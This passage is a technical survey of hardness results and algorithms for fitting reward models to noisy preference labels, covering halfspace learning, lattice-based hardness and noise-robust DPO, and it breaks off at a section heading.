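These proofs concern the exact optimum, so a fast algorithm might still come close to it. If the aim is to satisfy many labels, a very simple algorithm comes within a factor of 2 of the best possible number. It draws w at random and keeps whichever of w and −w satisfies more labels. With probability 1, w produces no ties on pairs whose responses have different features, so either w or −w satisfies each of those labels, and the better of the two satisfies at least half of them. Even the best reward can satisfy only those labels, which gives the factor of 2.

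The same w that satisfies the most labels also violates the fewest, but the two counts differ greatly in how well they can be approximated. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, credit Arora and others with the main result on violations. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a halfspace that misclassifies at most c times as many points as the best one, whatever the constant c.

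Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs and gets 10 wrong, and no reward satisfies more labels than the true one, which satisfies the other 990. The table shows what various guarantees would imply in this case.

| Guarantee | Labels satisfied | Labels violated |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy at least half the maximum | 495 or more | up to 505 |
| Satisfy at least 90% of the maximum | 891 or more | up to 109 |
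| Violate at most 10 times the minimum | 900 or more | up to 100 |
| Violate at most twice the minimum | 980 or more | up to 20 |

An approximation guarantee within a factor of 2 is excellent for the number of violated labels but useless for the number of satisfied ones. An algorithm whose guarantee is stated in satisfied labels would have to reach 99% of the maximum to ensure at most 20 violations.

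In this example, the better of w and −w violates at most 500 labels, which is 50 times the minimum, so choosing between them already gives a factor-50 approximation. In general, a factor-c guarantee improves on this simple method's bound only when OPT is below 1/(2c). The theorem on violations depends on datasets with a small share of wrong labels.

The early hardness results for maximizing the number of satisfied labels, listed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2009), were weak. Amaldi and Kann showed that guaranteeing more than 261/262 of the maximum is NP-hard, and later authors lowered the fraction to 415/418 and then to 84/85. None of these results ruled out a fast algorithm that always reaches 98% of the maximum, which in the example would mean satisfying at least 970 labels.

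### Ninety-nine percent possible, fifty-one percent out of reach

Feldman and colleagues and, independently, Guruswami and Raghavendra ruled out that possibility in 2006. They proved that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly classifies a fraction 1/2 + δ of a set of labelled points, even if some halfspace correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε of them. Guruswami and Raghavendra's result holds even if every coordinate of every point is 0 or 1.

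If P ≠ NP, then with ε and δ both at 0.01, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a reward that satisfies 51% of the labels, even when some reward satisfies 99%. The same gap holds for rankings with a free score for each response, but that proof relies on the Unique Games Conjecture. Half the labels can always be satisfied in polynomial time, so no theorem could lower the 1/2. The result also implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum number of violated labels within a constant factor. Here the best reward may violate 1% of the labels while the algorithm's reward violates 49%, a factor of 49, and a smaller ε makes the factor arbitrarily large.

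Feldman and colleagues prove their theorem by turning a graph into a set of inequalities. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. In graphs where each point has five links, it is NP-hard to distinguish those that have a cover of a certain size from those where every cover is larger by some fixed percentage.

The first step is to write this as a system of equations. Each point i has a variable xᵢ, which is meant to be 1 if the point is in the cover and 0 otherwise, and an equation xᵢ = 0. Each link between points i and j adds the equations xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 1. Exactly two of these three hold if at least one end of the link is chosen, and none hold if neither is. Every cover therefore satisfies the same number of link equations, and a smaller cover satisfies more of the equations xᵢ = 0. The largest fraction of equations that can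 be satisfied is below two thirds whether or not a small cover exists, but it is slightly higher if one does. If there is no small cover, enough equations are off by at least 1/3, whatever values the variables take.

An operation called tensoring then widens the gap by multiplying every equation by every other, as in (x₁ + x₂ − 1)(x₃ − 1) = 0. Expanding this gives terms such as x₁x₃, and replacing each of them with a new variable makes the equation linear again. A product fails only if both of its factors fail. The lowest achievable violation rate therefore falls from 10% to 1% in one system and from 20% to 4% in another, which raises the ratio between the two rates from 2 to 4. Feldman and colleagues show that giving the new variables values that are not products of the old ones does not lower these rates further.

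Tensoring makes both kinds of system look nearly satisfiable, so the proof alternates it with a second operation, boosting, which takes groups of equations and replaces them with weighted sums. If every equation in a group holds, all the sums hold too, but if even one fails by a clear amount, nearly all the sums fail, because the errors cancel only for rare choices of the weights.

For example, one system may violate 0.1% of its equations, while another must violate 10%. The equations are combined in random groups of 50, and each weight can take any of 100 values. In the first system, at most 5% of the groups contain a violated equation, so at least 95% of the sums hold. In the second, about 0.5% of the groups contain no violated equation, and at most 1% of the sums from the other groups hold, so at most about 1.5% of all sums hold. Feldman and colleagues choose the groups by short walks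 on a sparse, well-connected graph, which keeps the number of sums manageable. Repeating the two operations brings the satisfiable fractions arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, respectively.

The last step replaces each equation e(x) = 0 with two inequalities, e(x) > −t and e(x) < t, where failed equations are known to fail by at least t. Both inequalities hold if the equation does, and exactly one holds if it fails. The 1/2 in the theorem comes from this step. A system with 95% of its equations satisfied now has at least 95% of its inequalities satisfied, and one with 1.5% has at most 50.75%.

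Multiplying all the constants by a new variable, x₀, gives t·x₀ + e(x) > 0 and t·x₀ − e(x) > 0. These cannot both hold if x₀ is zero or negative, so a learner gains nothing by choosing such a value. The inequalities are now homogeneous, like the constraints that preference labels impose on w, so their coefficients can serve directly as difference vectors, with no threshold to remove.

In this theorem ε stays fixed as the dataset grows. Feldman and colleagues let ε and δ shrink under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that some problems in NP can't be solved even in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial time. Both can then be as small as 2^(−c√(log n)) for n labels and some constant c. This value falls slowly as n grows. If c were 1, it would be about 4.5% for a million labels and 1.3% for a trillion. The theorem therefore applies when a small share of the labels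 are wrong, but not when a huge dataset contains only a handful of mistakes.

### Simpler targets and richer outputs

Fitting a halfspace to preference labels is hard in the worst case even when a simple rule explains almost all of them. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues prove this for conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to hold at once. For example, an annotator follows a conjunction if they compare each answer with a standard refusal and prefer the answer only if it is correct, polite and short. A halfspace can express this rule by giving each condition a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 2.5. Even if some conjunction agrees with a fraction 1 − ε of the labels, it is NP-hard to find any halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε of them.

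The learner could also return a richer function than a halfspace, such as a polynomial threshold function, which labels a point by the sign of a polynomial that may include products of features. If the baseline response has all-zero features, comparing responses with it under a polynomial reward gives a polynomial threshold function. With 100 features, going from degree 1 to degree 2 adds 5,050 squares and products, and linear programming still finds a perfect fit if there is one.

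With noisy labels, the extra terms do not help in the worst case. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, proved that fitting more than a 1/2 + ε fraction of the labels is NP-hard for learners that output degree-2 polynomials, even if a halfspace fits a 1 − ε fraction. Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, extended this to every constant degree and to learners that combine any constant number of such polynomials in any way.

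Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple source of data for k features. Each example has a random label, +1 or −1. Every feature has the same tiny magnitude and the sign of the label, except for a small random share ε of the features, which are replaced with much larger random numbers. A halfspace that uses only one feature is correct whenever that feature is clean, which happens with probability 1 − ε. A halfspace that spreads its weight over many features nearly always includes some of the random numbers, which outweigh the tiny signal. Any halfspace that beats chance must therefore put much of its weight on a few features.

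The full proof gives each point of a network its own block of k features, one for each colour the point could have. The features that a good halfspace relies on then give a colouring that satisfies many of the network's links, and finding such a colouring is NP-hard. The argument is harder for polynomials because some can pass the simple test in ways that the proof cannot decode. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deal with this by using 10d blocks at once, where d is the polynomial's degree.

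All of these theorems apply to learners that output a halfspace, a polynomial of constant degree, or a combination of a few such functions. They do not cover improper learners in general, and the known hardness results for those learners assume more than P ≠ NP.

### When there are only a few features

The NP-hardness proofs also need the number of features to grow with the data. For a fixed number d, Johnson and Preparata give an exact algorithm. One can always turn a best closed hemisphere until its boundary passes through one of the points, without losing any that it contains. The algorithm tries each of the n points in this role, projects the others onto the boundary, and solves the remaining problem with one dimension fewer. When two dimensions are left, it turns w through a full circle, as in the five-comparison example. (Open hemispheres take some extra care but no more than a constant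 factor in time for fixed d.)

The total time for n comparisons and d features grows as n^(d−1)·log n. With 5,000 comparisons, this is about 1.5 trillion steps for four features and more than 10^34 for ten. Johnson and Preparata recommend the method for four dimensions or fewer. It could fit a reward based on a few hand-scored qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, but not one based on the 768 numbers in the final hidden state of GPT-2 small.

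More recent exact algorithms still have the dimension in the exponent. He (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, describes one that lists the possible ways a plane can divide the data, in time proportional to n^(d+1). He's analysis favours it over branch and bound, a general search method that discards groups of candidates when it can prove that they are too poor. However, Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, cite older algorithms that take time n^d for the same problem. (Their halfspaces have a threshold, so d of their dimensions correspond to d + 1 features in a linear reward.)

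An algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n, such as n³, multiplied by a function of d alone could be practical for moderate d, even if that function grew quickly. Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote (2009) prove in *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* that the maximum feasible subsystem problem is W[1]-hard in the dimension. This is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, because theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem has one.

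The proof starts from the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all linked to one another, or all unlinked. It turns this into a geometric problem whose dimension d is proportional to k, with one candidate solution for each way of choosing the k points and constraints that encode the links. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving logical satisfiability problems takes time exponential in the number of variables. An algorithm that solved the geometric problem in time n^(√d) would speed up the graph search, and through it satisfiability, enough to contradict the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent in the running time therefore has to grow in proportion to d.

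Munteanu and colleagues show that finding the best linear classifier for n points in d dimensions must take about n^d steps if a certain conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no algorithm can determine in time n^(d−c), for any c > 0, whether any d + 1 of n points lie on a common plane. The proof replaces each point with a red copy and a blue copy, shifted by a tiny distance in opposite directions. A plane that passes between the two copies classifies both correctly, while any other plane puts both on the same side and gets only one right. A plane can always separate d of these pairs, but it can separate d + 1 only if d + 1 of the original points share a plane. Finding the best classifier therefore also determines whether such points exist.

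The n^d bound also holds without any conjecture for algorithms whose only information about the points comes from testing which side of a plane a point is on. The known exact algorithms work this way. A separate proof gives a weaker bound of about n^(d/2), based on the conjecture that it is hard to find k numbers in a list that add up to zero.

In these hard datasets, even the best halfspace gets barely more than half of the labels right. With 2,500 original points in ten dimensions, there are 5,000 labelled copies, and the algorithm must decide whether the best halfspace gets at least 2,511 of them right or at most 2,510. The proof therefore implies little about a dataset in which 99% of the labels agree with one reward.

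When there is a lot of data, an approximate answer takes less time to compute than an exact one. Munteanu and colleagues cite an algorithm that falls short of the maximum by at most a fraction ε of the labels and takes time of about (1/ε)^d after one pass through the data. For ε = 5%, this is roughly 3 million steps in five dimensions and 10^13 in ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their lower bound nearly matches this time, because on fewer than 1/ε points an answer this close has to be exact. They note that the bound does not rule out algorithms that take time 2^(1/ε) multiplied by a polynomial in d. The 2006 theorem rules them out if P ≠ NP, since for a fixed ε such an algorithm would run in polynomial time.

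### When there are only a few wrong labels

Repairing a dataset with ten wrong labels in a thousand by trying every set of ten would mean solving about 2.6 × 10^23 linear programs, one for each set. This method still counts as polynomial time if the number of wrong labels stays at ten as the dataset grows.

Minimal conflicts allow a faster search when there are also few features. If the labels are inconsistent, linear programming can find a conflict of at most d + 1 labels, at least one of which must be dropped. The search tries dropping each of them in turn, repeating the process on the remaining labels until they are consistent or k labels have been dropped. This takes about (d + 1)^k linear programs. With five wrong labels, that is about 161,000 programs for ten features, which is manageable, but about 270 trillion for 768 features. Giannopoulos and colleagues report that the problem is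 tractable, in the sense they use, if both d and k are small.

The problem probably remains intractable even when k, the number of dropped inequalities, is small. *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems* (Bérczi, Göke and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is W[1]-hard in k. The proof uses only inequalities that limit the difference between two unknowns, such as a requirement that one response outscore another by at least three points. A linear reward can encode these margins with one extra feature. The problem is easier when each response has its own free score and the labels record only which response was preferred. It can then be solved in time 4^k·k! multiplied by a polynomial.

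### Exact fitting with integer programs

These results don't imply that any particular dataset is hard, and software often solves NP-hard problems of moderate size. The usual method is to write the problem as an integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Optimizing over iid distributions and the Beat the Average game* (2024) uses this method for a maximum feasible subsystem problem from probability theory. The paper proves by hand that at most 28 of the 30 inequalities in the smallest version can hold together. For a version with 9,690 inequalities, it sets up an integer program for commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX.

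For preference labels, give each pair i a variable eᵢ that is 1 if the reward may violate the label and 0 if not. The program minimises the sum of the eᵢ, usually with a term that keeps the weights small, subject to

yᵢ(w·zᵢ) ≥ 1 − M·eᵢ,

where M is a large number. If eᵢ = 0, the reward has to satisfy the label. If eᵢ = 1, the right-hand side is so far below zero that the demand disappears. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) attributes this formulation to Brooks.

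A solver first lets the eᵢ take fractional values, which gives a convex problem and a lower bound on the number of violations. It then fixes some eᵢ at 0 or 1 and repeats, discarding any branch whose bound exceeds the fewest violations found so far. This works well only if the bounds are tight, and a large M makes them nearly useless. With 1,000 labels and M = 1,000, the solver can satisfy every constraint by setting w = 0 and every eᵢ to 0.001. The eᵢ then sum to 1, so the bound is at most one violation, even if every reward violates at least 300 labels. If M is too small, the program may exclude the best reward.

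*Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) looks for smaller values of M that are still safe in a closely related classification problem. One of its methods solves an extra linear program for each data point. This is inefficient for large datasets, so the paper also gives rules that need fewer linear programs. Another exact method avoids M by working with minimal conflicts. Amaldi and colleagues describe the problem as choosing the smallest set of labels that includes at least one from every conflict. There can be exponentially many conflicts, so the solver cannot list them all, and an exact algorithm they cite works from a partial list.

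## Why a more flexible reward model does not escape the worst case

Most deployed reward models are neural networks, which the NP-hardness proofs do not cover. Even if the best linear reward is hard to find, a network that predicts the labels equally well might be easy to train.

A developer could also train a preference classifier, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one the annotator will choose, without scoring either. It may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no reward model can do. Training either a neural reward model or a preference classifier is improper learning, in which the best linear reward is only a benchmark. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, suggest viewing this task as learning from labels that follow a halfspace, except for a fraction OPT that an adversary has corrupted.

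A more flexible reward model can take much less time to fit. A disjunction is a rule that holds if at least one of several conditions does, such as preferring an answer if it is correct or cites a source. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2^n ways to choose the conditions. Instead of searching through them, Kalai and colleagues fit noisy disjunctions with polynomials, which takes time of about 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, for any distribution of the features. Showing that flexibility does not help enough for halfspaces therefore requires a separate proof.

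### Coin flips as a benchmark

*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) explains why the usual NP-hardness argument fails for improper learners. The argument relies on the difficulty of telling whether any halfspace fits the data. A fast proper learner would settle the question, because it would find a good halfspace whenever one exists. An improper learner might fit the data with some other function even when no halfspace does, so its success doesn't show that a good halfspace exists.

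The proof compares data that a halfspace nearly fits with data whose labels are coin flips. No function, however flexible, can predict a fresh coin flip better than chance. A large network can memorise some random labels, but by a standard estimate, a network that takes B bits to write down will almost certainly fail to fit even 51% of them once there are more than about 3,500B labels. A learner that beats guessing on every dataset that a halfspace nearly fits can therefore tell such data from random data. If no fast algorithm can tell them apart, no fast learner of any kind can beat guessing on every dataset that a halfspace nearly fits.

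The method still needs a problem that is hard on random inputs. Daniely and colleagues first assumed that a broad family of random constraint problems was hard, and concluded that no fast learner gets within a constant factor of OPT. About a year later, as Daniely recounts, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted the assumption. Other hardness results for improper learners rested on different assumptions but ruled out only exact learning. They left open the possibility of a fast learner with error always within 1.001 times OPT, which would be accurate enough for practical use.

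### Hidden signs and Daniely's theorem

Daniely closed this gap in 2016 with a narrower assumption, about XOR constraints. Each constraint fixes the product of K of n unknown signs, each +1 or −1, as in x₂·x₅·x₉ = −1. In a long list of random constraints, every choice of signs satisfies about half of them. The task is to distinguish such a list from one in which some choice of signs satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the constraints.

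When η is zero, Gaussian elimination solves the task. It fails when even a few constraints are wrong, because it combines many constraints and one wrong one spoils the result. More constraints make the task easier, and the best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) of them. Daniely assumes that, for some constants c > 0 and η < 1/2, the task is hard for every K when there are n^(c√K·log K) constraints. For large K, this is far fewer than the known algorithms need. He also cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms, including statistical algorithms and a strong family of convex relaxations called sum of squares, fail with noticeably fewer than n^(K/2) constraints.

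If the assumption holds, then for any constants η > 0 and c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most

1/2 − 1/n^c

on n features, even when OPT is at most η. (This η is unrelated to the one in the assumption.) With 1,000 features and c = 1, the learner would be unable to guarantee 49.9% error on data where some linear reward might get 99.9% of the labels right. The theorem applies only once n is large enough, and it does not give the size. Under a stronger assumption, in which K grows slowly with n, OPT can itself shrink towards zero as 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)), for any constant ν > 0.

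To prove this, Daniely turns each constraint into a labelled example. With probability 1/2, he negates one of the constraint's signs and reverses the label. If the constraints are random, the labels are coin flips independent of the examples. If there is a hidden choice of signs, it still predicts nearly all the labels, but each prediction is a product of K signs, which a halfspace cannot compute directly.

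A polynomial can usually compute this product from the sum of the signs. Suppose K = 100. The sum of 100 random signs is always even and lies between −22 and 22 about 98% of the time, which leaves 23 possible values. A polynomial of degree 22 can take the right sign at each of them. Adding products of features as extra coordinates turns the polynomial into a halfspace. To make OPT small, Daniely then replaces single constraints with majority votes over groups of them. If the hidden signs satisfy 60% of the constraints, they satisfy most of a random group of 101 about 98% of the time.

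Daniely adapts the argument to prove, without unproven assumptions, that no efficient statistical query algorithm does better than guessing on such data, even if a halfspace classifies nearly all of it correctly with some margin. The bound applies, at least roughly, to the usual gradient training of neural reward models.

### From lattices to layers of labelled points

The refuted assumption of 2014 shows the risk of relying on the hardness of random problems. Tiegel (2023) proves a similar hardness result from a firmer assumption in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Cryptographers believe that it is hard to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, even to within a polynomial factor. Tiegel's theorem assumes this, and refuting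 the assumption would take a fast algorithm that works for every lattice, not just typical ones.

The proof uses continuous LWE, a version of Learning With Errors that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. Each sample pairs a random Gaussian vector x in n dimensions with a number u between 0 and 1. The number u is the fractional part of the sum of γ(s·x) and a little noise, where s is a secret direction and γ is a known constant. If the sum is 7.31, for example, u is 0.31. The task is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which u is random and unrelated to x.

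The problem is hard only if there is noise and the constant γ is large. Without noise, lattice basis reduction finds the secret quickly. Bruna and colleagues give a simple algorithm, based on the covariance matrix of selected samples, that takes about exp(γ²) time, so it is fast when γ is small. Their hardness proof requires γ to be at least 2√n.

Tiegel turns the samples into labelled points by flipping a coin to choose each point's label. If the label is +1, he looks for a sample with u close to 0 and keeps its vector x. Then γ(s·x) is close to a whole number, so the kept points lie in thin parallel layers, perpendicular to s and a distance 1/γ apart. If the label is −1, he looks for a sample with u close to 1/2, which gives a second set of layers halfway between the first. He also trims the layers slightly so that those with opposite labels never overlap.

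With n = 100 and γ = 20, layers with the same label are 0.05 apart. The points have a standard deviation of about 0.4 in every direction, so there are roughly eight layers of each label per standard deviation. Someone who knows s can project the points onto it and see the labels alternate. In a projection onto a typical other direction, the layers blur together and the points with either label look like the same Gaussian cloud.

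A polynomial can separate alternating layers, which a single plane cannot, but it needs a root along the direction s in each gap between neighbouring layers. Tiegel uses a polynomial of degree 4d that is negative on the 2d innermost layers labelled −1 and positive on all other layers. It misclassifies only the −1 layers farther out, which contain few points because the Gaussian density falls off quickly. In the example, where d = 24, the polynomial has degree 96 and gets about 0.13% of the labels wrong.

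The last step makes the polynomial linear by using monomials as features. For two coordinates and degree 2, the features are

(1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²).

The polynomial x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is negative inside a circle and positive outside, becomes a linear reward with weights (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) on the features (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). In the same way, Tiegel's polynomial becomes a halfspace in M dimensions, where M is the number of monomials of degree at most 4d, so OPT is at most the polynomial's error. The weight on the constant feature acts as the threshold, so the hardness carries over both to comparisons with a baseline and to pairs drawn from one model.

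### Why beating a coin flip would solve the lattice problem

Suppose a fast learner guarantees at most 49% error on every dataset where OPT is this low. Given samples that may contain a secret, we apply Tiegel's recipe, train the learner on half of the resulting points, and measure its error on the rest.

If there is no secret, u carries no information about x. Selecting samples by their value of u then leaves an ordinary Gaussian cloud with coin-flip labels, and every predictor has an error of 50% on fresh points. If there is a secret, the learner's error is at most 49%. With 100,000 fresh points, chance variation is about 0.16 percentage points, so a cutoff at 49.5% almost always gives the right answer. Detecting a smaller advantage over guessing takes more test points, which is why Tiegel can rule out any error of 1/2 − 1/poly(M), meaning any advantage that shrinks no faster than a fixed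 power of 1/M. The test works whether the learner's predictions come from a linear reward, a deep network or a large language model acting as a judge.

Bruna and colleagues showed that an algorithm that detects the secret would also solve lattice problems. Their reduction uses the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. It starts with a point that differs from some dual vector by a short, unknown offset, and computes the point's inner product with random lattice vectors. The dual vector contributes a whole number to each product, so the fractional part depends only on the offset. With some Gaussian noise added, these fractional parts form continuous LWE samples whose secret direction is that of the offset. A solver can therefore find the offset, and with it the nearest dual vector. A quantum procedure uses the solver repeatedly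 to generate shorter and shorter lattice vectors.

Because this reduction has a quantum step, it relies on lattice problems being hard even for quantum computers. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, convert ordinary LWE directly into the continuous version, so we need only assume that lattice problems are hard for classical computers.

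### Where easy ends and hard begins

In M dimensions, according to Tiegel, the problem is easy if OPT is at most of order (log M)/M. It is hard if OPT is as large as

exp(−(log M)^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Here "easy" means that a polynomial-time learner can do better than guessing, and "hard" means that none can guarantee it. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* still cites Daniely and Tiegel in 2026 for the hardness of beating a guess when nothing restricts the features.

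The table gives (log M)/M for the three hidden-state widths mentioned earlier, using natural logarithms and setting the unspecified constant to 1.

| Features M | (log M)/M | Wrong labels per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (small GPT-2) | 0.87% | 865 |
| 4,096 (LLaMA 7B) | 0.20% | 203 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 0.08% | 77 |

Fitting a reward is easy when so few labels are wrong that a learner can hope to draw a sample with none. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give a general method for adapting a learner designed for clean data so that it tolerates errors. For halfspaces, one can draw many small samples, run linear programming on each, and keep the reward that best predicts the labels on fresh pairs. Each sample needs a few times as many pairs as there are features for its fit to predict new labels. With 4,096 features, that might be 16,384 pairs. If 0.05% of labels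 are wrong, about one sample in 3,600 contains no errors, so a few thousand linear programs will probably include a clean one. If 1% are wrong, the chance that a sample is clean is below 1 in 10^71.

The formula for the hard side does not give usable numbers for a specific M, because it leaves out a constant in the exponent and applies only when M is sufficiently large. With c = 0.1 and M = 4,096, it gives 0.12%, which is less than the 0.20% on the easy side but does not contradict it. As M grows, exp(−(log M)^(1−c)) eventually exceeds every fixed negative power of M, such as 1/√M. If OPT is about 1/√M, neither the algorithm nor the theorem applies, and the difficulty is unknown.

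For the degree-96 polynomial with n = 100, M, the number of monomials, is about 5 × 10^57. Writing down a single example with that many features takes more than 2^100 steps (about 10^30), while the theorem's assumption concerns algorithms that take fewer. M grows more slowly than 2^n, so the theorem does apply once n is large enough, but M is still very large. With n = 10,000 and a similar OPT, M is roughly the square root of 2^n and has about 1,400 digits.

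When the number of features is realistic, the secret direction is easy to find. A polynomial of degree 8 in 6 dimensions has 3,003 monomials, which fit into LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features. It gets about 15% of the labels wrong, and a computer can find the secret direction by trying a fine grid of directions.

The proof also requires a stronger assumption than the usual one that no polynomial-time algorithm solves lattice problems. M is so much larger than n that an algorithm polynomial in M may take nearly exponential time in n. Tiegel therefore assumes that no algorithm solves continuous LWE in time 2^(n^δ), for any δ below 1. Gupte and colleagues describe the matching assumption for ordinary LWE as widely believed. They note that breaking it would lead the US standards agency NIST to reconsider the parameters of its LWE-based encryption and signature schemes.

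### Neural reward models and preference classifiers

Both theorems cover neural reward models and preference classifiers trained in polynomial time. For every such training method, there are distributions of features and labels on which the trained model does no better than guessing, even though a linear reward gets nearly every label right.

A larger network can represent a good solution, but no efficient training method reliably finds it. In Tiegel's example, a network with one hidden layer of about 100 units could project each point onto s and switch its answer at each boundary between layers of the data. It would get more than 99% of the labels right, and with enough units it could do better than any linear reward on the same features. Gupte and colleagues mention another proof, based on continuous LWE, which shows that even a single neuron with periodic output can be hard to learn.

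Developers usually train the whole network, so it can also learn new features. This does not help here either, because the M monomials are all products of the n coordinates of x, and the labels are already hard to predict from x itself. Pretraining also does not help, because s is a random direction, and earlier text contains no information about it.

Pretraining exposes a network to a great deal of text about what people like, so its features may make an annotator's choices much easier to predict than a random secret. The theorems do not imply that any particular distribution of text is hard, so a network that learns well from real comparisons with flipped labels would not contradict them.

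The wrong labels in Tiegel's data also follow an unusual pattern. If the polynomial is taken as correct, each point's label is either always right or always wrong, and all the wrong ones lie in the outer layers. An annotator would produce this pattern by judging almost all pairs perfectly but reversing the preference every time on one rare kind of pair. Occasionally pressing the wrong button would instead spread mistakes over all kinds of pairs.

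## Careless labels: when random mistakes are easy to correct and when they are not

Careless annotators make mistakes at random, so their labels need not produce the worst-case datasets that an adversary could create by choosing which labels to flip. Whether a fast algorithm can then find a good linear reward depends mainly on how much information it is given about each label's chance of being wrong.

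### Labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights w\*. If half the pairs have a true score gap of 1 and half a gap of 2, about 19% of the labels contradict w\*. Fitting is still easy because the expected logistic loss is convex and w\* minimises it. For a pair with true gap s, the derivative of this loss with respect to the fitted gap g is σ(g) − σ(s), which is zero when g = s. The true weights give g = s on every pair, so gradient descent leads to them. They also have the lowest possible disagreement rate, OPT, because they always predict the more likely label. The learner therefore reaches OPT without minimising the disagreement rate directly.

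With a finite dataset, the fitted weights are slightly off. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound this error for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In the linear case, with n labels and d parameters, their bound is proportional to √(d/n) divided by the smallest slope that σ can have over the gaps the model allows. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, where annotators nearly always agree, so their labels give little information about the gap's size.

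### Correcting for flips at a known rate

Now suppose each Bradley-Terry label also flips with probability ρ, whatever the pair. The annotator's recorded choice is the first response with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(s).

When each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ρ = 20%), a reward gap of 2 produces 73% agreement instead of 88%, so it looks like a gap of 0.99. A gap of 5 looks like 1.36. Ordinary logistic fitting would therefore shrink the larger gap much more than the smaller one, and a linear reward that cannot match all the distorted gaps can order some pairs wrongly.

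The logistic loss allows a simple correction. Write t = y(w·z) and ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). Since ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t, flipping a label adds t to its loss, so flips add ρt on average. To cancel this, subtract ct from the loss of every recorded label, for some constant c. The subtracted term changes sign when the label flips, so on average it removes only (1 − 2ρ)ct. Choosing c = ρ/(1 − 2ρ) makes the two amounts equal, and the corrected loss is

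ℓ(t) − ρt/(1 − 2ρ).

For ρ = 20% and t = 3, the original loss is 0.049. The corrected loss is −0.951 if the label is unchanged and 4.049 if it is flipped, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−0.951) + 0.2 × 4.049 = 0.049, the same as the original loss. The corrected loss is also convex, because t is linear in w and subtracting a linear term doesn't change the curvature. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same loss as a weighted difference between the losses of the two possible labels. They suggest applying the formula to other losses too, but the result is not always convex. For instance, the corrected version of the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) is not convex, because the difference between the hinge loss at t and at −t is not linear.

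Randomly flipped labels make the gaps between rewards look too small, and label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, shrinks them further. It trains on (1 − ρ)ℓ(t) + ρℓ(−t), which equals ℓ(t) + ρt, and the added term ρt discourages large gaps.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that, even with the correction, random flips at rate ρ multiply their error bound by 1/(1 − 2ρ), so a given accuracy requires 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at ρ = 10% and 25 times as many at ρ = 40%.

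The corrected loss also falls without limit as t grows. If a model has enough features to fit every recorded label, flips included, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by limiting the length of the weight vector. Overestimating ρ causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 10%, annotators record the better response 80.5% of the time at a gap of 2. If a developer assumes a rate of 20%, no finite gap can explain more than 80% agreement, so minimising the loss pushes the gap towards infinity. The theory takes ρ as known, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

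They tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true scores. They kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed and flipped each label with probability 40%. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, DPO with label smoothing 0.83, and DPO with the corrected loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they instead trained separate reward models and used them for reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the correction. Smoothing therefore helped in this second test, even though it biases training in the wrong direction.

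This test suits the method unusually well because the flips are uniform by design. The true flip rate in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues is unknown, but with an assumed rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

### Uniform flips without Bradley-Terry

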